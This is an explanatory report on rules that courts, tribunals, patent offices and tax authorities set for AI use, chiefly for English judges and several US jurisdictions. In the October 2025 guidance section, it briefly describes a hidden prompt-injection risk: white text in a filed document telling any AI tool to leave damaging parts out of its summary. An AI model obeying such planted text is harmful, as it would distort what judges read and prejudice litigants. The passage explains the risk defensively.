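# How courts, tribunals, patent offices and tax authorities decide which tasks AI may do

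## Who makes these rules, and whom do they bind?

Since 2023, courts, tribunals, patent offices and tax authorities in many countries have issued rules on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in legal proceedings. Some rules cover which parts of their own work judges and officials may give to AI. Others cover what lawyers, litigants and witnesses may prepare with AI, and whether they must disclose it. *Appendix C*, a survey by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria on changes to its law, lists documents from courts, ministries and lawyers' associations in more than a dozen countries. The documents follow no common model and differ even on whether lawyers must disclose their use of AI.

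### The technology

Nearly all of these rules concern generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini are familiar examples. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word.

Rule-makers have less trouble with other kinds of AI. Since 2016, English courts have accepted that software may learn from a lawyer's sample which documents in a large collection are likely to be relevant. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on civil cases in England and Wales by a Civil Justice Council working group, also sets aside tools that correct spelling, transcribe speech or tidy formatting, because they add nothing of substance. The group could not agree about AI in legal research software, whose results may end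 up in a written argument.

A hallucination is false output presented as fact, such as an invented case or quotation. The English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains that a public chatbot predicts the most likely combination of words instead of drawing its answers from an authoritative database, so those answers may be wrong. An invented citation looks like a real one, and a reader can catch it only by looking it up. In June 2023, a New York federal court sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who had filed a brief citing cases that did not exist.

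A public AI tool is open to anyone, and its operator may keep or reuse what people type in. Under the English guidance, judges should regard anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". A secure tool is covered by a contract that keeps the user's data confidential. Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025) records a justice minister's statement to Parliament in November 2025 that judges had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judiciary has since tightened its terms, and that an approved tool must keep data in the UK, offer enterprise data protection and have no access to the web. Such terms deal with confidentiality but do not stop a model from inventing a case, so judges must check the output of approved tools too.

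### The bodies

Courts regulate their own judges and staff, and control what other people file. In England and Wales, judges set their own AI policy. A minister said in November 2025 that this was because the judiciary is constitutionally independent.

Tribunals decide disputes in particular fields, such as immigration, employment or tax, by applying law to facts. Lawyers call tribunals outside the ordinary courts quasi-judicial. The English judicial guidance covers tribunal members as well as judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. According to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration cases among others, reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities cited by lawyers during 2025, and its claim form now includes a statement of truth for the lawyer to sign.

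Advisory councils can propose rules but not make them. The terms of reference in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* state that the Council has a statutory duty to keep the civil justice system under review. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Council advises the Lord Chancellor, the judiciary and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. The Council's final report on AI, published in October 2026, contains 15 recommendations, according to the Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. None is binding until the Rule Committee or another rule-maker acts.

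A patent office both grants rights and judges disputes over them. At the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), examiners decide applications, and two boards, one for patents and one for trademarks, hear appeals and contested cases. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) so covers both applications and board proceedings. The office also disciplines practitioners. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney in August 2026 for submitting a chart with citations that generative AI had invented.

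Tax authorities discipline advisers but do not judge cases. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this through its Office of Professional Responsibility. The office has exclusive responsibility for overseeing lawyers, accountants, appraisers and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, according to Larry's Tax Law's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In* (2026). A taxpayer who disputes a bill goes to a court or tribunal, whose own AI rules then apply.

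### The people

Rule-makers sort people into three groups. One group is the decision-makers, meaning the judges, tribunal members, examiners and officials who decide a matter, and the rules for them usually cover their staff too. The worry is that a machine might make the decision and a person only sign it. English judges are therefore personally responsible for whatever is issued in their names.

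The representatives who put a case to the decision-maker are lawyers, patent attorneys and tax advisers, and they owe professional duties that a regulator can enforce. Litigants in person, who conduct a case without a lawyer, have no regulator. The Civil Justice Council's working group observed that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but cannot rely on unrepresented parties in the same way. It was also reluctant to discourage litigants in person from using AI, since a chatbot may be the only source of help for some of them. The Council's final report did not resolve this conflict and asked for urgent work on guidance for litigants in person.

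Witnesses and experts supply evidence. English procedure wants a witness's statement to be in the witness's own words so far as practicable, and a language model that rewrites a sentence may change what the witness meant. An expert gives an opinion, and may use AI to form it if the other side can see how. The Council's final recommendations reflect these differences. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement, as reported in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). An expert would describe any such influence in enough detail for opponents to test it. Lawyers would make no general declaration about their written arguments.

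A person's role in the proceedings matters more than their profession. For example, a solicitor who signs a witness statement as a witness of fact would have to make the witness's declaration.

### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

Statutes have the greatest force, but the ones that matter most here are older than generative AI and do not mention it. Sections 6713 and 7216 of the US Internal Revenue Code, for example, punish tax preparers who disclose a client's return information without authority. A preparer who pastes a return into a public chatbot risks making such a disclosure.

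Regulations, court rules and practice directions, which supplement a court's rules of procedure, rank below statutes. Breaking one has legal consequences. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas put its AI rule into its local civil rules in 2024. The rule requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under a separate heading. The Civil Justice Council counts practice directions as rules, and in its final report it asks the Rule Committee to write one on AI.

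A standing order applies to every case before the judge or court that issues it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered anyone filing a paper prepared with generative AI to disclose it, identify the AI-generated passages, name the tool, explain how it was used, and certify that every citation had been verified. Penalties include fines and referral to the state bar. Duties can therefore differ between judges. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found that one magistrate judge in the Northern District of Illinois requires no disclosure. A national rule could make these duties uniform, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a federal rulemaking project is in trouble over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, and that officials are moving towards shelving it.

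Guidance has no legal force of its own. The USPTO wrote in its 2024 notice that the document "does not have the force and effect of law", but the rules it explains do, including the duty of candour that everyone involved in a patent application owes the office. Similarly, an IRS alert of June 2026, which Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes at length, applies Circular 230, the existing regulations on tax practice, to AI. An adviser faces no penalty for ignoring such guidance, but can be disciplined for breaking the regulations it explains.

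No English court rule yet deals specifically with AI in written arguments, but a lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaches existing professional duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court set out its powers in such cases, which range from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. Canada's Federal Court issued a "notice" that requires parties to disclose AI-generated content. Singapore's Supreme Court issued a "guide", and failing to follow it can lead to an order to pay costs, among other remedies.

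### Four possible answers

For any one task, a rule-maker can give one of four answers.

- **Allowed.** The user may go ahead with no special duty attached to AI. The Illinois Supreme Court comes close to this for court filings: its policy is that nobody should discourage the use of AI or require its disclosure.
- **Allowed on conditions.** The user must do something more, such as check the output, disclose the use, keep to an approved tool or obtain permission. The Texas first-page rule is of this type.
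- **Discouraged.** The rule-maker advises against the use but does not forbid it. The English judiciary lists legal research and legal analysis as tasks "not recommended" for AI.
- **Banned.** The user may not do it. The High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits judges from using AI for decisions or legal reasoning.

Whether a rule allows AI to do a task is separate from whether the rule is legally binding. The English judiciary tells judges never to type confidential information into a public chatbot, but the document containing this ban has no legal force. A ban may also have exceptions. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, requires an affidavit to state that AI did not generate its content, but in exceptional cases the court may permit AI for an annex or exhibit.

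When no rule addresses the use of AI for a task, the answer depends on the general rules. The 2025 edition of the White Book, the standard commentary on English civil procedure, noted that no specific guidance covered generative AI in witness statements. Its editors still concluded that the "own words" requirement appeared to rule it out.

### One task, several answers

The rules for summarising a long document with AI depend on who does it and with what tool. An English judge may use AI for this, but must make sure that the summary is accurate and must still read the underlying documents, which limits the time saved. If a clerk does the work on a court-issued laptop, the judge should also make sure that a service manager at the courts agency has approved the use.

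Under the October 2025 guidance, a judge could paste a published judgment into a public chatbot, but not a confidential medical report. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out how judges would adopt AI. The judges now allow only approved tools, so a judge can no longer paste even a published judgment into a public chatbot.

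English lawyers already use AI to summarise background material for a statement of case, the document that sets out a party's claim or defence. The Civil Justice Council sees no need for them to declare this if the responsible lawyer's name is on the document. The same summary in a Texas brief would require the first-page notice, and in a case before Judge Arteaga, the lawyer would have to point out the passages that AI wrote. A US tax adviser who uses AI to summarise a client's papers must use what the IRS office calls "secure, enterprise-approved AI" and review the summary before it goes to the client or the IRS.

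Witnesses have the least freedom to use AI. If a witness asks a chatbot to summarise a year of emails and bases a trial statement on the summary, the chatbot has influenced the substance, so the witness could not honestly sign the declaration that the Council recommends. For statements not meant for trial, the working group had earlier raised the option of letting AI summarise background facts or the history of the case without disclosure. It also doubted that experts need always disclose using AI to extract material from voluminous documents.

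No AI rule applies to a litigant in person in England for this task, but the judge may ask whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made.

### Timeline

The footnotes of the USPTO notice and of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's survey supply most of the early dates.

- **6 June 2023:** Judge Baylson, of a federal court in Pennsylvania, issues a standing order on AI in filings.
- **22 June 2023:** A federal court in New York sanctions the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.
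- **23 June 2023:** Manitoba's Court of King's Bench issues a practice direction requiring parties to declare AI use.
- **December 2023:** The judiciary of England and Wales publishes its first AI guidance for judges.
- **11 April 2024:** The USPTO publishes guidance for everyone who files papers with it.
- **7 May 2024:** The Federal Court of Canada requires parties to disclose AI-generated content.
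- **June 2025:** The High Court in London decides *Ayinde*.
- **24 June 2026:** The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues its alert on AI in tax practice.
- **27 August 2026:** The USPTO posts its first discipline order over AI-invented citations to a patent's own record.
- **9 October 2026:** The judiciary of England and Wales publishes its position statement on judicial use of AI.
- **30 October 2026:** The legal press reports the Civil Justice Council's final recommendations on AI in court documents.

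## What may judges in England and Wales use AI for?

Judges in England and Wales may use AI for much of their work, so long as they make the decisions themselves and take responsibility for the result. The limits come from the guidance for judicial office holders, which the judiciary first published in December 2023 and revised in April and October 2025, and from the position statement of 9 October 2026, which deals mainly with how the judiciary chooses, tests and supervises AI tools.

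Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, summarised the guidance in three points in an April 2026 speech to the City of London Law Society, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Each judge may choose whether to use AI. Judges are solely responsible for whatever goes out in their name. Those who use AI should use only secure systems.

### The October 2025 guidance

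The guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary ends with examples of tasks that do and do not suit AI. Judges may use AI to summarise large bodies of text, suggest topics for a presentation, and help with administration, such as writing, summarising and prioritising emails, transcribing and summarising meetings, and composing memoranda. Most of this is office work, but a summary of the parties' documents can influence a judge's view of the dispute.

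The tasks "not recommended" for AI are legal research and legal analysis. The judiciary advises judges against using AI to find new information that they cannot check independently. A judge who half remembers a case may still ask a chatbot for its name, because the judge will recognise the right answer, but should then confirm it in an authoritative legal source. Asking about unfamiliar law is riskier. The judiciary warns that chatbots' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and historic material, and that wrong answers are "not infrequent". The only reason it gives for not recommending AI for legal analysis is that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

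According to the United Kingdom's respondent in the *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), judges who ignore this advice break no rule of court, but they can still be disciplined for misusing AI. The compilation is from the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe.

The judiciary uses firmer language about evidence. Judges "must always read the underlying documents", and AI cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence. A judge can use a summary to get an overview of a large file or to find a passage again, but cannot decide the case from it. The duty to read the documents also gives some protection against white text, which a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could hide an instruction in a document telling any AI tool to leave out the damaging parts. A judge who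 had read the document would not see the instruction, but would probably notice the gaps in the summary.

Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so the UK respondent to the CCJE concluded that they need not tell the parties they have used AI. Litigants will therefore usually be unable to tell whether a passage in a judgment began as a chatbot's summary.

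The guidance does not mention using AI to draft a judgment, build a chronology, remove identifying details before publication or check a finished text. Its lists give only examples, so these uses fall under the general duties to protect confidential information, check the output and take responsibility.

### Changes since 2023

When the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published the first edition of its AI guidance, judges had no secure AI tool and were advised to assume that any tool could make public whatever they typed into it. By April 2025, a routine software update had put Microsoft's Copilot Chat on all judicial devices, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Whatever judges typed into it while signed in to their judicial accounts stayed private. The April edition added a section on the tool and lengthened the list of administrative tasks.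 The two changes are probably connected, since judges need a private tool if they are to use AI for tasks such as summarising a confidential meeting.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure tools | None yet; treat every AI tool as public | Copilot Chat, with its own section | No section on Copilot Chat; judges must make sure a tool is secure before using it |
| Administration | Composing emails and memoranda | Also summarising and prioritising emails, transcribing and summarising meetings | Same as April |
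| Legal research | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended; check final material against authoritative sources |
| Legal analysis | Not recommended | Same wording | Same wording |
| Underlying documents | No express duty to read them | No express duty to read them | Judges must always read them |
| Paid subscriptions | Use one if you have it | Same advice | No such advice |
| White text | No mention | No mention | Warning |

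The October edition is the strictest of the three. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* notes that it came out after a run of immigration cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. The edition warns judges that the sources a chatbot cites may also be made up. The older advice on paid subscriptions assumed that they were generally more secure than free accounts. There was less need for that advice once every judge had a secure tool on their computer.

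The sentence on legal analysis has not changed since December 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. Birss told the City solicitors that these systems were becoming more capable "before our eyes".

### The position statement of October 2026

The guidance is for judges and their staff in their daily work, while the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the position statement to guide senior judges as they work with the Judicial Office, the courts agency and the Ministry of Justice on introducing AI. The two overlap because the statement also limits what an individual judge may do, although the judiciary describes it as complementing the guidance without overlapping it.

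Its firmest limit, as given in Scottish Legal News' *England*, is that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Discretion covers the choices the law leaves to the judge, such as whether to admit a late document. The guidance contains no explicit ban of this kind, but a judge could infer one from the passages on personal responsibility and on reading the evidence. The judiciary's stated aims are to protect judicial independence and public confidence.

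The ban on displacing a judge's assessment of evidence still allows AI to help with the evidence. A judge could have AI list the dates on which two witnesses met, and the judge would then decide what the meetings prove. Asking AI which witness to believe would be hard to reconcile with the statement.

Rose reports that the responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The guidance called only for an accuracy check. Approval goes further, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give the wrong emphasis.

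Under the guidance, judges had to satisfy themselves that a tool was secure. They may now use only centrally approved tools. The ban on web access means that a general chatbot cannot look up a case, and can work only from the judge's documents and what the model learned in training. In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg quotes a part-time judge who was already finding the secure Copilot "not very adept" in April 2026. It could not find sources of law as easily as the big commercial models, which the judge attributed to restrictions on what it could access.

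The judiciary's own guidance discourages using AI for legal research, but specialist legal databases may prove to be an exception. The UK respondent to the CCJE named Westlaw, a commercial legal database, as one supplier of the AI that judges use, and reported in March 2026 that a pilot was evaluating certain AI tools for legal research. It is reasonable for the judiciary to test a use it discourages if the aim is to find out whether the advice should change. Rose and Scottish Legal News do not list legal research among the pilots in their reports on the October statement.

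Those pilots covered:

- summarising material
- transcription
- redaction, meaning the removal of sensitive details from a document
- putting text into accessible language
- building chronologies
- document analysis
- administrative and leadership tasks.

The judiciary first piloted lower-risk uses in controlled settings, testing how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how to handle sensitive material. The judiciary says the pilots shaped the statement, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News gives an error rate or an estimate of time saved, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well the tools did. This matters a good deal for chronologies, because a missing event is much harder to spot than a wrong date.

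The lead AI judge will chair a central steering group that supervises how the judiciary develops, tests and introduces AI tools. It must assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead, and judges can take concerns to it. In March 2026 the UK respondent knew of no body overseeing judges' use of AI except a data protection panel, and wrote that each judge decided whether a use was necessary and proportionate. Those answers reflect one person's knowledge and were incomplete on at least one point. The respondent described the judges' AI as generic commercial software, but a few weeks later Birss spoke of a second secure system that the courts agency and the ministry had developed in-house.

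It is unclear whether the group's control over new "uses" covers only formal projects or also individual judges' use of the approved Copilot. If it covers individual use, a judge would have to ask before using Copilot for a new kind of task. The statement's focus on adoption by senior judges and officials suggests that it covers only formal projects, in which case judges can continue to find new uses for Copilot themselves.

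Ministers will also propose uses for AI. In June 2026 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts and AI tools for judges, aiming to cut record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026).

### How judges use it

Birss has given the most detailed account of everyday use. After writing a judgment, he asks the secure Copilot on his computer to check it for internal inconsistencies, which he calls "remarkably effective". He does not always agree with its suggestions, but they have led him to clarify the wording of draft judgments. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me." He accepted that clerks and judicial assistants could do a similar job, but a machine does it in seconds.

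Judges also use AI to prepare anonymised judgments, above all in family cases, where publication would otherwise expose the people involved. The judge writes the judgment as usual, AI suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Some judges told Birss that, besides names, the tool had picked out combinations of details that could identify someone, which lawyers call jigsaw identification. For example, a child's school, a parent's job and the date of an accident might together identify the child, though none would alone. As well as saving time, AI can let courts publish more judgments by helping to anonymise them safely.

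His other examples were more routine. The judiciary, the courts agency and the ministry were looking at an in-house transcription tool. The version of Copilot for judges with leadership roles could search emails and files, so he no longer had to look for old messages by keyword. The Judicial College, which trains judges, had compiled a library of prompts for Copilot.

The part-time judge who wrote to Rozenberg asked large language models to review all the judge's published judgments for bias, tone, consistency and readability. The rule on approved tools now bars judges from using public chatbots for this, at least if reviewing one's own judgments counts as judicial work.

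Drafting judgments with AI is more sensitive. Rozenberg notes that Birss was probably the first senior judge to put an AI-generated paragraph into a judgment, before the first guidance existed. By May 2026 Birss had hinted that having AI write a ruling from scratch would go too far, and he knew of no judge who had done so. Two months earlier, the UK respondent to the CCJE had mentioned isolated cases in which judges produced judgments using AI and faced disciplinary action. Both statements can be true, since a judge can use AI to produce a judgment without having it write the whole text.

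### VP Evans v HMRC

Judges rarely explain in a decision how they used AI, and they have no general duty to do so. Judge Christopher McNall chose to in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a First-tier Tribunal tax decision of 22 August 2025. The eleven underlying appeals concerned capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, but in this decision he ruled only on which documents HMRC, the UK tax authority, had to hand over. The taxpayers asked for five categories. McNall ordered disclosure in four, narrowing two of them, and refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

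In a closing section on AI, McNall explained that he had used Copilot Chat, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries only as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine". He thought the application suited this approach because it was a separate case-management point that he could decide on paper, without hearing evidence or judging anyone's honesty.

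McNall also relied on a 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals told tribunals to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions swiftly. He took from the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC* the test that a fair reading of a decision must show the judge's own independent judgment.

Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* says this is apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline goes a little further than McNall did, since the drafts he described were summaries of documents. But he wrote that he had used AI "principally" for summaries, so he may also have used it for other tasks. He also read the April 2025 guidance as mandating Copilot Chat. That edition introduced the tool without requiring judges to use it, and the rule on approved tools came more than a year later.

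In *VP Evans*, McNall had five sets of written submissions and their enclosures to read, so checking the summaries against the originals was manageable. A judge with several thousand pages of evidence would gain more from a summary but find it much harder to check.

### Legal analysis and document analysis

The judiciary discourages using AI for legal analysis but has piloted it for document analysis. These positions are consistent if the two terms mean different things, but neither the guidance nor the press reports of the statement define them. Suppose a buyer sues over a late delivery and the file contains 4,000 emails. Finding every email that mentions the delivery date, and flagging two that contradict each other, would be document analysis. Deciding whether the delay breached the contract would be legal analysis. Deciding whether the emails show that the buyer agreed to wait falls between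 the two. AI could do this from the documents alone, but the answer would be a finding of fact, and the statement reserves the assessment of evidence to the judge.

Judges may now use only approved AI tools, but approval does not resolve the guidance's objection to using public chatbots for legal analysis. The conditions for approval that Rose and Scottish Legal News report concern where data goes and who can see it, and meeting them does not make a model reason any better. In April 2025 the judiciary told judges that all of the guidance applied to Copilot Chat as well. The October edition dropped that sentence along with the rest of the section. A judge who now wants Copilot's view on a point of law finds general advice against legal analysis, but the reason given covers only public tools. The cautious course is to follow the advice, since the judiciary has not withdrawn it.

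Birss's own routine doesn't fit neatly into either category. A tool has to do some analysis of legal reasoning to notice that one paragraph of a judgment contradicts another, and he reports that it does this well. The use is safe because he wrote the text and can check each suggestion against it in a minute or two. The exception for half-remembered cases also relies on the judge being able to verify the result quickly. But a judge would have to do the research anyway to check an analysis of unfamiliar law.

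## How do the lists for judges in other countries differ?

The English judiciary controls both the tools that judges use and the tasks they use them for. Courts elsewhere tend to concentrate on one or the other. Some list the software judges may use, and others list the tasks judges may or may not give to AI, such as translating a letter or deciding which witness to believe. A few leave the choice to local courts or individual judges. The United States has examples of all these approaches, because the federal courts and the courts of each state write their own rules.

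### Lists of tools

In October 2023, Utah's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, prohibited every generative AI tool that its interim rules did not expressly permit, according to *AI Information*, a web page about the rules. The ban applies to court-related work and to any use on a court-owned device. A Utah judge who wants AI help with a speech or a ruling therefore has to check first whether the tool is permitted.

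In October 2025 the Council unanimously approved a framework with a policy that outlines appropriate uses of the permitted tools, prohibits unverified output and protects confidential information, according to the Utah Judicial Council's *Judicial Council Meeting Minutes* (2025). At the same meeting, members discussed AI fabrications and reviewed how to make scanned documents readable by software. A tool that cannot read a scanned exhibit may leave it out of a summary, and this is easy to overlook because there is no false citation for the judge to catch.

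The Utah Judicial Council's *Judicial Council Meeting Agenda* (2025) includes a committee's draft rule requiring employees to notify the judge and get approval if they use AI on work the judge has given them. A judge takes responsibility for a ruling based on a law clerk's memo, but may not be able to tell that a chatbot wrote part of the memo.

New York's interim policy of October 2025 covers all court work by judges and court employees, on any device. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) includes the policy's list of approved products. The list separates private tools, which the court system controls, from public ones. Judges may use both private tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and public ones, such as the free version of ChatGPT.

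Nobody may put confidential information into a public tool. New York also bars users from uploading any document that a party has filed in court, even a public one. A court might later seal the record, or a party might have failed to black out a sensitive detail, and the upload would make the exposure permanent.

New York's court system prohibits paid ChatGPT subscriptions, whereas the English judiciary used to advise judges to use a paid account if they had one. New York does not explain the ban, but it also forbids people to use court devices for any AI program that requires payment or agreement to terms of use, unless the court system has supplied the program. The court system is probably concerned that employees would be making their own contracts with AI companies.

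New York's policy requires users, including judges, to complete a training course before they start using AI. However, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts, which supports state court systems, knew of no state that had made AI training mandatory for judges.

The New York courts also advise that general-purpose AI, public or private, is "not suitable for legal writing and legal research", and that judges should never let AI take part in the decisions they have an ethical duty to make. This advice is not among the policy's mandatory requirements, which deal mostly with products, data and training. Under the last requirement, approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A judge may therefore forbid staff to use an approved product for some of their work.

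The court system tells users to verify the output of AI features in established legal research platforms, but the October 2025 list contains no such platform. Read literally, the policy forbids judges to use those features. A subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts drafted the policy. The committee (2026) has since attached separate ethical recommendations for judges and their staff to its annual report.

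A court's list of approved tools depends on which tools are available to it. New Jersey's court administration has built its own AI system for state judges, Law360 reports, while Quebec's courts are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the province's municipal courts announced common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. The courts wanted to protect confidential data, keep the human element in judging, and help the public understand how judges might use the technology. Carolino (2026) reports in *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI* that they also aimed to address the lack of a secure and authorised tool in each court. English judges were in a similar position in December 2023.

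### Lists of tasks

The fullest list of tasks is in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for state and federal judges across the United States. Five judges and a professor who works in both law and computer science published it in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. They speak only for themselves, so no court has to follow the guidelines.

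They list fourteen uses. Several are office work, such as scheduling hearings and sending standard notices. A judge may also use AI to search and summarise depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial), exhibits and briefs, and to build a timeline of events. AI may also help the judge check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out a relevant authority. In England that last task would probably count as legal analysis, for which the judiciary does not recommend using AI.

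Dixon and colleagues allow legal research with AI only if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. Judges may find this condition hard to apply, since they seldom know what a company trained its model on. It is also a weak safeguard, because a model trained on every reported case can still invent one. A tool that retrieves the text of real judgments and links to them helps more, because the judge can check each one.

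Besides accuracy and confidentiality, their reasons include the risk that a judge may become "anchored" to the first answer AI gives, or accept an answer because it fits what the judge already believes. Judges who ask AI for information or advice also risk relying on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut.

Pennsylvania lists permitted tasks and also requires approved tools. Its Supreme Court's interim policy took effect on 8 December 2025, and allows judges and staff to use generative AI for work only as the policy sets out. LLRX's *Courts Adapt to the Challenges of Generative AI* lists the permitted uses as summarising documents, drafting communications or memoranda, preliminary legal research, making public documents easier to read, and helping people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Justices Issue Rules on AI Use for State’s Courts* (2025) reports that the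 court warned staff that AI may miss nuances a person would consider.

Two days after the policy took effect, the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board issued its own guidance, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The board accepts that AI may help with preliminary research or drafting. But it says AI "cannot and should not replace" a judge's discernment in deciding cases or judging whether a witness is credible, because that would undermine public confidence in the courts.

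The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board also says judges have an ethical duty to understand the basics of AI, even if they never use it, because lawyers, litigants and witnesses will. It tells judges to let staff use AI only as far as the judge can supervise them. It recommends keeping track of AI use in chambers, because the Supreme Court's policy would allow a disclosure duty to be added later. The guidance is not binding, but a judge who follows it may be able to rely on that in disciplinary proceedings.

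The Kerala High Court's ban on AI in decisions and legal reasoning is stricter. A judge there probably could not ask AI for a first draft of the reasons in a judgment, even if the judge planned to rewrite it.

### Courts that leave the choice to others

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025 but has not published it. Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), described the guidance in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that October, after the committee's chairman had asked two judges about specific cases.

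According to the letter, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including decision-making. It recommends "extreme caution" when using AI on novel legal questions, and independent verification of all AI output. It also says judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The guidance leaves the approval of tools to local courts, and encourages them to consider defining the tasks for which those tools may be used.

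Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the Sedona guidelines, told Law360 that each of the 94 US federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. Federal judges in different districts may therefore work under different rules, while municipal and appeal judges in Quebec share the same guidelines.

The interim guidance may not last much longer. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the task force that wrote it, described the group's progress after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. The task force had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance, and expected to present more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report.

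California's Judicial Council also leaves the choice to local courts, but under rule 10.430 any court that did not ban generative AI had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Each policy must forbid entering confidential information into public tools and using AI to discriminate unlawfully. It must also require people to take reasonable steps to check the output and to remove biased or offensive content. A court may also allow only certain tools or tasks. By March 2026 most of the 58 superior courts, the state's trial courts, had decided to allow generative AI, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*.

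These policies must cover everything that court staff do with AI, but they need not cover judges' adjudicative work, meaning the hearing and deciding of cases. The local policy of the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025), for example, leaves that work out. A separate state standard, numbered 10.80, covers it but offers only guidelines, under which judges "should" do what the rule says court policies "must" require. California judges thus face firmer rules when they use AI for a staff memo than for a ruling. Judicial independence is the likely reason, since administrators can tell judges how to do office work but have much less say in how they decide cases.

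The rule requires little disclosure of AI use to the public. A public document needs a label if its final version consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrote one sentence of an AI-written notice could argue that it didn't need a label. Judges should consider disclosing AI use in adjudicative work but are not required to.

### Six tasks compared

In the table, "silent" means that the document does not deal with the task. The federal row relies on Conrad's letter, so it may leave out tasks that the guidance itself covers.

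| | Transcription and translation | Summarising filings | Legal research | Drafting reasons | Assessing evidence or credibility | Researching facts outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Not mentioned in the letter | Not mentioned in the letter | Extreme caution on novel legal questions | Not mentioned in the letter | Caution against delegating decisions; evidence not mentioned | Not mentioned in the letter |
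| Sedona guidelines | Allowed for unofficial or preliminary versions | Allowed | Allowed if the tool was trained on reputable legal authorities | Editing and proofreading allowed; silent on writing the reasons | Great caution with tools for bail and sentencing; silent on credibility | Warning about information the parties cannot rebut |
| New York policy | Translation software approved for language staff; silent on transcription | Allowed; filed documents in private tools only | General-purpose AI unsuitable; output of legal platforms' AI features must be checked | General-purpose AI unsuitable for legal writing | AI must not make decisions; silent on evidence | Silent |
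| Pennsylvania ethics guidance | Silent | Silent, but the state Supreme Court's policy allows it | AI may help with preliminary research | AI may help with drafting | AI cannot replace the judge on credibility | Silent |
| California standard 10.80 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

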